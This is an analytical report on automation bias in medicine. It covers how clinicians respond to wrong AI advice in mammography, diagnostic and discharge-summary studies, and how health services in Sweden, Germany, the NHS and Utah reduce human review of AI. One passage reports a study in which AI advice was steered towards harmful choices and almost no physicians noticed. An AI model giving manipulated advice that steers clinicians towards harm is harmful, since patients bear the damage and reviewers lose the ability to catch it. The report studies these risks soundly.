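Radiologists grade mammograms by how likely cancer is, on a scale called BI-RADS. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

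Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Training also seemed to help in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of decisions about breast imaging. The simulation involved only 20 residents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A colleague's mistaken note might therefore do similar damage, but an AI used at hundreds of hospitals could repeat the same mistake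 at all of them.

Developers hoped that explanations would help clinicians spot bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with AI models they had deliberately biased. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts that clinicians diagnosed less accurately with the biased advice, and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. This is not very surprising, because highlighting part of a lung on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but the same highlight could accompany a correct or mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia.

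### Doctors given faulty advice from a chatbot

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how doctors respond when a language model gives them wrong advice. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

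*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered faulty advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. These scores cover all six vignettes, but the faulty advice had planted errors in only three. If the whole loss came from those three, it was about 28 points on them. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

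Both groups in the trial had ChatGPT, so the results show that physicians did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that wrong advice is worse than none. If physicians working alone would have scored 75%, for example, correct advice would have raised their score by about ten points and the faulty set would have lowered it by only two. The comparison in Dratsch's study has the same limitation.

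In an unreviewed 2026 preprint, which Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurological intensive care. When the researchers steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The result is worrying evidence about sabotage, but advice designed to mislead may be harder to resist than an ordinary mistake.

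Experiments that also measure how clinicians do without AI give a better idea of how much harm its errors cause. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI's errors were ones it actually made, but the researchers chose cases so that three of the six contained at least one misleading prediction. For the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing its predictions. With the AI, they gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones.

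A dermatology experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found a smaller loss, with professionals' accuracy falling from 51.0% to 43.9% on the cases with misleading advice. Both experiments therefore found harm, but the losses of 12 and 7 percentage points were much smaller than the gaps in accuracy between good and bad advice.

### How AI can help on average and still do harm

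AI advice can also improve diagnosis, though not always. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues did find that AI improved physicians' diagnoses, according to *AI Consilium*, but physicians using the AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

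Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw CORA's choice and its citations, judged whether the citations supported that choice, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

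CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. Scaled down to 100 cases and rounded, the results look like this:

| | AI right (88 cases) | AI wrong (12 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 64 | 7 | 71 |
| Doctor right after seeing the AI's answer | 78 | 4 | 82 |

The doctors gained 14 correct answers where the AI was right and lost 3 in the 12 cases where it was wrong. Their average improved because the AI was usually right. The doctors were supposed to catch the AI's errors, but they caught only a third after seeing its answers. Without the AI, they would have answered more than half of those 12 questions correctly.

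Overall accuracy would improve despite this problem even if the AI were much worse. If doctors kept responding the same way, the AI would have to be wrong in about 47 of 100 cases before the losses cancelled out the gains. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy might therefore conclude that its doctors were catching the AI's mistakes.

By the same figures, the doctors would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6% if they had accepted all of CORA's answers. They corrected 31 of the AI's errors but got 67 decisions wrong where it was right. Exam-style questions probably favour the software, because someone has already selected and written down the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor has to find those facts first and may notice something that never reaches the AI. Still, the result shows that having a doctor check every output can lower accuracy when the doctor rejects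 good advice.

CORA's citations did not reliably help physicians tell good answers from bad ones. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a different one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without establishing it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder.

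### Doctors who improved on bad advice

An experiment on sepsis treatment gave a more encouraging result. Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model that recommends a combination of the two based on how similar patients fared. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's choices appeared better overall than those of the original doctors, but the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case.

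The researchers then gave six complex vignettes to 228 US critical care physicians, and a panel of five experts rated every possible treatment. Physicians working without the AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the AI's recommendation would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, so they did not just follow it, but their improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant.

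Physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without its advice. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. But when the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a similar treatment, such as the same drugs with less fluid, and those alternatives were often good. Some said the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

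The results may differ from those for the dermatology questions partly because doctors can lower a recommended dose they think is too high, but can only keep or reject a diagnosis on a multiple-choice list. The sepsis doctors were also specialists, and their cases were difficult enough to make them suspicious of a simple answer.

### Errors in discharge summaries

In all of these experiments the clinicians were choosing a diagnosis or a treatment, but a clinician checking an AI-written document may have dozens of statements to verify. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department, first reported as a preprint in October. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or that a language model drafted for a doctor to check. They analysed 117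 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The errors arose in real work rather than being planted.

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, so they were not simply signing them without review. They removed 18 of 22 additions unsupported by the child's record but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Twenty of the 44 errors survived, about one for every three drafts.

Errors are easy to miss when software expands an abbreviation. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If a draft gives the wrong one, a doctor who checks the notes will find "MS" and may be satisfied. An invented illness has no source in the notes, which may be why the staff member in London noticed that Annie's draft was wrong. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by having the software leave ambiguous abbreviations as they are or ask the doctor to choose the meaning.

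None of the 117 final records for doctors contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. With only 58 AI drafts, however, this result is consistent with a true rate of such discrepancies of up to about 5%. The AI drafts made no measurable difference to how well families understood the instructions.

Human editing can remove useful material as well as mistakes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in South Korea write notes for 50 cases with and without AI drafts. JUCM reports that the edited drafts scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for notes written without AI. For completeness, the edited drafts scored 4.23, better than the 4.03 for notes written without AI but slightly worse than the 4.34 for the unedited drafts.

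### Which kind of review works best

One proposal is to have the doctor record a judgement before seeing the AI's output. She then has to examine the patient's information herself and has something to compare the output with. All of the physicians in the dermatology study did this, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. They might have abandoned more if they had seen its answer first, but Chanda and colleagues did not test that order. Everett's trial tested both orders, and each improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but that overall improvement does not show which order works better when the AI is wrong.

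Recording the doctor's first judgement is useful even if it does not change her behaviour. A hospital that keeps both answers and later learns the diagnosis can fill in the 100-case table for its own staff. Without the first answer, the hospital cannot tell whether a doctor made a mistake herself or copied it from the AI.

Another approach is to focus human attention on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. The 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this with a second group of clinicians by replacing the AI's doubtful predictions with a message that it deferred to the clinician. These clinicians were 55% accurate, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions and 62% for clinicians working without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level, but clinicians missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI.

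The participants may have taken a missing AI prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though each of them had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean that. The experiment also favored the software, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to identify and hide every wrong prediction, whereas real software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

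Such guesses matter even more if people review only the flagged cases and the rest take effect automatically. Suppose the software is wrong in 12 of 100 cases and flags 20 for review, including 8 of those 12. Reviewers who catch half of the errors they see will stop four, and the other eight will get through, four of them without any review. No experiment described here tested this arrangement, although trials in cancer screening have come closer to it.

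A second reader can catch errors that the first one missed, but only if the two tend to miss different errors. If each reader independently misses 30% of the AI's errors, both will miss only 9% of them. They may miss nearly the same 30% if both read the same convincing but false summary. The second reader therefore needs the original documents and should not see the first reader's opinion. None of these experiments measured how much a second human reader would help.

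Hospitals could also use an AI as the second reader, but its opinion may not be independent. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, a 2026 study by Lopez, Everett and colleagues, describes this problem. If a doctor tells the AI what she suspects, it may repeat her mistake in more polished language. It is safer for her to ask for the AI's opinion before giving her own.

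Some direct evidence supports warning clinicians about AI uncertainty. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's team gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case warnings together, so the gain could have come from either.

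The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. Their task was fairly easy because the researchers, not the models, had written the errors. In practice, models trained on similar material may share a mistake, and the light will then be green even though the doctor needs a warning.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding more information to the screen did not make participants better at telling good AI advice from bad. The AI was right 75% of the time. With one display, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode only 35.4%. They made more good decisions overall with the second display, about 67% compared with 62%, because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right.

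The sepsis experiment also compared ways of presenting advice. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time when they saw a single recommendation, 47.9% when they saw two or three options to consider, and 42.9% when they saw options to avoid. Only the rate for options to avoid was statistically significantly lower than the rate for a single recommendation. The other two formats were supposed to leave more room for independent thought than a single recommendation, but some physicians found conflicting options frustrating, and many wanted to know what to do instead of what not to do.

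### Whether reviewers learn from the AI's mistakes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from experience when to distrust an AI. The first of its two experiments had a final sample of 105 physicians recruited online. An AI had supposedly classified 60 fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned the result.

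Despite 60 rounds of feedback, participants generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn that the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the second experiment, they also failed to realise that the drug had no effect.

Acting on a false label can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a doctor treats 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive to a drug and 14 of the 30 labelled barely sensitive. She should expect about 18 recoveries in the first group and 13 in the second. The first group seems to respond better, but only because she treated more of its patients. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the treated patients in one group with those in the other. Hospital staff have a harder task, because they may not learn the outcome for months, if at all.

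### Applying the results to hospitals and banks

Experiments probably make some errors easier to catch than they would be at work. Three wrong recommendations out of six should make an attentive doctor suspicious. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, performance dropped sharply when the AI's quality fell, then partly recovered as people adapted. A doctor who has seen 199 good summaries has had no earlier errors to make her suspicious of the 200th. Qazi's physicians also had more than 12 minutes for each vignette, while the Cigna doctors rejected claims in seconds.

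In other respects the experiments may exaggerate the danger. No patient suffers if participants are careless, and they cannot re-examine the patient or ask a colleague. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used fixed text instead of a consultation in which the doctor is still asking questions.

There is a little indirect evidence from real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. A classifier could not reliably tell the specialists' notes for these patients from notes for other patients. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not just adopt the chatbot's assessments. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the notes would also look alike if doctors copied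 a chatbot that usually reached the same conclusions they would have. The comparison also does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

Newer models will make fewer mistakes than the ones in most of these trials. CORA used Llama-4 Scout to answer the physicians' questions, and on a larger set of similar questions the system was right 93% of the time with GPT-5. If the AI gave 7 wrong answers in 100 instead of 12, and doctors behaved the same way, it would lead them to abandon only one or two correct answers. But doctors could reasonably trust a better model more, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

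This evidence all comes from medicine, so it is only a rough guide to how loan officers or risk analysts would behave. A loan officer differs from a doctor in ways that could matter, since she may be paid for the number of loans she makes and it can take years to find out whether a borrower repays. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists studies of wrong AI advice in other settings, including choosing food and solving mazes.

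A bank that already tests its loan officers with planted errors could run a comparable experiment by adding a second group. One group would review old applications with the accounts and AI-written credit memos, and the other would review the same applications with only the accounts. The first group's results would show how many errors officers catch, and comparing the two groups would show whether officers judge the same loans better without the memos.

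## Clinical systems allowed to work with fewer human reviewers

Some health services are deliberately removing human checks, mainly because skilled reviewers are scarce and most of what they review is normal. In a Swedish breast screening trial, AI replaced the second radiologist for most women. In parts of the NHS, software can discharge people from the urgent skin cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing the photograph. In Utah, a company is working towards renewing prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Experiments with written cases can show how often doctors miss an AI's errors, but not how removing a check affects patients. The evidence for these changes ranges from a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women to a few monthly reports from a company about its own service.

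### Two readers for every mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. In Germany they do so independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague before deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. Even with two readers, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

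Double reading also requires radiologists to spend a great deal of time on images from healthy women. In the control group of the Swedish trial, they did about 420 readings for each cancer they found.

### How MASAI chose between one reader and two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with the AI system Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

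Radiologists could see Transpara's score from the start, but they could see its marks on suspicious areas only after finishing their own reading. The researchers wanted the score to influence them. A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should raise fewer false alarms, and one who sees a score of 10 should look harder. But if Transpara gives a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer, the only radiologist who reads it will not expect to find cancer.

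| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms. They still used their own judgment, recalling only 39% of the women the software placed in the top 1% of risk, although the researchers had told them to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

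MASAI removed one reader and gave the remaining one AI support. Its results are good evidence for the two changes together, but they don't show what a second reader would have added for women with low scores.

### Why interval cancers matter

When a health service removes a reader, it cannot tell at the time which cancers are missed as a result. Doctors diagnose some of them later as interval cancers, which are found between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. They are not included in the number of cancers detected at screening, so MASAI needed at least two years of follow-up to measure its main outcome.

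*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI than with standard double reading. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes this as a reduction. But the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. It did meet its more modest goal of showing that the rate with AI would be no more than 20% higher.

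That margin allows more harm than it appears to, because many interval cancers are invisible at screening. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme, and only 31% showed visible signs. If the same share applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group would have been visible at screening. A new method that missed 50% more visible cancers would then raise the total number of interval cancers by only 16%. Harm on that scale is unlikely because the observed rate fell, but the trial cannot quite exclude it.

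The larger uncertainty is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance could explain part of the gap. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, so AI detected them earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms. The trial's sensitivity figures, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, cannot distinguish between these possibilities because every detected cancer counts as a success in the calculation.

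Hernström and colleagues reply that most of the extra cancers were invasive and that AI support did not increase detection of the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. This is reassuring about DCIS, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because if AI mostly found cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI-screened group next time. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that studies of those rounds and of cost-effectiveness were still needed.

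### PRAIM: a larger study without random assignment

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the software's maker. Two radiologists read every mammogram whether or not they used AI, so PRAIM did not test removing a reader.

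Vara's software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. If a radiologist using the software judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, a "safety net" alert prompted her to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. Showing the alert only after the radiologist has made her own judgement limits automation bias.

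Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the viewer to read the normal-tagged mammograms quickly, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Suppose a radiologist reads 600 normal-tagged mammograms with AI and 400 others without it. Nearly all the cancers will be in the group without AI, even if the AI has no effect on her reading.

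The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists. After this adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Before the adjustment, the recall rates were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without, so the apparent advantage on recalls depends on the statistical adjustment.

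The adjustment is sensible, and several alternative methods gave similar results, but it cannot correct for unrecorded reasons, such as a radiologist changing viewers because something in the image bothered her. PRAIM also reports a placebo analysis, in which no effect should appear. It found a difference of 0.8%, with a plausible range from about 10% lower to 12% higher, so some bias may remain. PRAIM raises more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI does, because DCIS made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women.

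Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if no one had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving those mammograms unread would therefore have avoided about 95 recalls for each cancer missed. A health service might reasonably accept that tradeoff. But the calculation includes only detected cancers, and the study had not yet reported its interval cancer results.

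### DERM and the urgent skin cancer pathway

Only about 6% of people whom British GPs refer urgently for suspected skin cancer turn out to have it, while a shortage of dermatologists keeps people with painful conditions such as psoriasis waiting. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, is meant to remove harmless cases from the urgent queue. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and the software assigns it to one of several types. If the lesion could be more than one type, the software assigns the most serious.

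A dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes, and no professional has to review the image. This autonomous use goes further than MASAI did.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which technologies to use. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. After objections, a review panel decided that NICE's committee had not followed the framework for such early decisions, and that following it would have led to approval. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. The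 panel based its decision on the committee's own findings, so the two disagreed mainly about how much uncertainty to accept.

In those findings, DERM missed fairly few cancers. In one study it caught 94% of cancers, compared with 97% for dermatologists judging photographs. In another it caught 96%, compared with 94% for dermatologists who saw the patients in person. Neither study formally tested whether the methods were equivalent. DERM correctly cleared 45% of harmless lesions, compared with 77% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. It did about as well on harmless lesions as dermatologists working from photographs.

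A second read by a dermatologist would catch some of the cancers DERM misses. If 60 of 1,000 people entering the pathway have cancer and DERM catches 95% of cancers, it misses 3. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a second read would raise the detection rate to about 98%, leaving about 1 missed. If DERM clears 42% of harmless lesions, the rate assumed in the company's economic model, dermatologists would have to review nearly 400 discharges to find the 2 extra cancers. At the company's price of £17 a review, that is about £3,400 per extra cancer found.

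A second review seems worthwhile when it finds a cancer, but it also keeps many healthy people in the queue. Second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges, even though DERM was catching at least 96% of cancers there. If dermatologists review every discharge and reverse nearly half, DERM saves them little time.

NICE requires a professional's review for people with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence comes from white patients. In the company's data, DERM had missed no cancers in people with darker skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small. If the data included ten cancers, for example, catching all ten would be consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 74%. Only about 2% to 4% of patients need the extra review, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. For everyone else, NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis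 technology* suggests that a hospital consider starting with second reads and move to autonomous use once it is confident in how its staff use DERM.

About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM, including those under nails, on the palms and soles, or hidden by hair. DERM also recognises only six types of benign lesion. A patient with an inflammatory condition that a dermatologist could have diagnosed at an urgent appointment may instead have to wait for a routine one. NICE therefore wants to know whether DERM frees up dermatologists' time overall or only moves their work from urgent to routine appointments.

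### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah let the company Doctronic test an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test a product. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs.

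The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and whether the drug is working, and looks for interactions with other drugs. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The list of drugs it can renew also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

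Doctors are supposed to step back in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon afterwards, and in the third they check only a random sample. Healthesystems says the first two phases cover 250 and 1,000 patients, while Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The difference matters because reviews of this size can miss rare harms. If one renewal in 1,000 would cause serious harm, doctors who reviewed 250 would have a 78% chance of seeing none, and after 1,250 the chance would still be 29%.

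Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Agreement is a weak test if the doctor and the software are missing the same information. The system relies on a record of which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, which does not reliably include blood tests, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail since her last appointment and she doesn't know it, nothing in the record would lead the software to refuse her usual drug, and a doctor reading the same record would probably approve it too.

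On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the concern about phase one, but the pilot is meant to move on to phases in which a doctor no longer reviews every renewal.

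Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed the missing records in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which concedes that a full medical record matters most in chronic illness. It nevertheless recommends that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment. The office argues that doctors, telehealth companies and pharmacists already renew prescriptions with limited information, and that running out of medicine harms patients. It also worries about the 22% of Utah adults without a primary care provider. That figure overstates the harm a stricter rule would do, because the option the office rejected would still have let people without records use Doctronic after the free appointment.

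The memo also shows that the original exclusions had gaps. The list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and several clinical experts had reviewed it before the launch. But the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring up-to-date laboratory results for two blood thinners and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel. It also wanted a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised the concerns in public.

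The published results are limited. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the scheme, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed two monthly reports from the company and no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had postponed most of those measurements until later phases.

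The state set numerical pass marks for a second renewal pilot, with the company Legion Health. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Five disagreements in the first stage would be too many. In its letter about Doctronic, the state requires "consistent safety" before phase two but gives no figure. A numerical pass mark is easier to enforce, but trivial and dangerous disagreements count equally towards it.

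### Drift, lost skill and results from one product

Software can change after a trial. PRAIM's AI models were updated three times during the study, and MASAI tested only version 1.7.0 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist reads mammograms scored below 10, so the share of those cancers read by one radiologist would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. That update probably helped, but another could raise the share again.

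Interval cancers appear too slowly and are too rare to give early warning of a problem with the software. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year would expect 88 at MASAI's control rate, and chance alone could easily move that number by 18 in either direction, about as much as the 20% increase the trial set out to exclude. The share of mammograms with each score is available immediately, and a sudden change in it would be a reason to investigate before anyone knew whether the software had missed a cancer. In MASAI, only 7.2% of women received a score of 10, although Transpara's maker had set the software to give that score to about a tenth.

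Neither MASAI nor PRAIM was designed to measure whether radiologists lose skill when they rely on AI. In MASAI, the same sixteen radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. If working with AI had weakened their unaided reading, detection in the control group would have fallen and made the AI look better than it was. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the control group's detection rate was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,033 women in MASAI. Together with the final total, this implies a rate of about 4.5 per 1,000 among the remaining women. The drop is small enough to be chance, and the two sets of women may have differed, but a loss of skill would also lower the rate.

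Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI better, since its advantage grew over the trial. Both could be true. A screening programme could find out by having radiologists regularly read a set of old mammograms without AI. It would also need some people who can still read mammograms well without AI in case the software fails. In MASAI, it failed for 342 women, who then had ordinary double reading.

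MASAI's results come from one AI product, one make of mammography machine and a region where radiologists call few women back for more tests. Most of the radiologists who read its scans were very experienced. PRAIM was broader, with 119 radiologists and five makes of machine, but it used different software and kept both readers. Together, the studies make it likely that AI can help radiologists find more cancers in many places, but the evidence for dropping the second reader comes mainly from southwest Sweden.

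### The conditions behind each decision

A health service can judge a proposal to remove a human reviewer by checking whether the AI system has a narrow task, whether its performance has been measured against usual care, whether cases can be returned to a person, and whether the system will be monitored afterwards.

| | Task | Comparison with usual care | Way back to a person | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
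| MASAI | Choose one reader or two and mark suspicious areas | Randomised trial | A radiologist reads every mammogram | Interval cancers over at least two years |
| PRAIM | Tag normal mammograms and warn about suspicious ones | Adjusted, without random assignment | Two radiologists read every mammogram | Checks by the supplier; longer follow-up planned |
| DERM | Sort photographs of certain skin lesions in adults | Accuracy compared with dermatologists | A dermatologist reviews suspected cancer and pre-cancer | Three-year evidence plan |
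| Doctronic | Renew existing prescriptions for listed drugs | Agreement with reviewing doctors only | Uncertain cases go to a doctor, and patients can ask for one | Monthly reports, then random checks |

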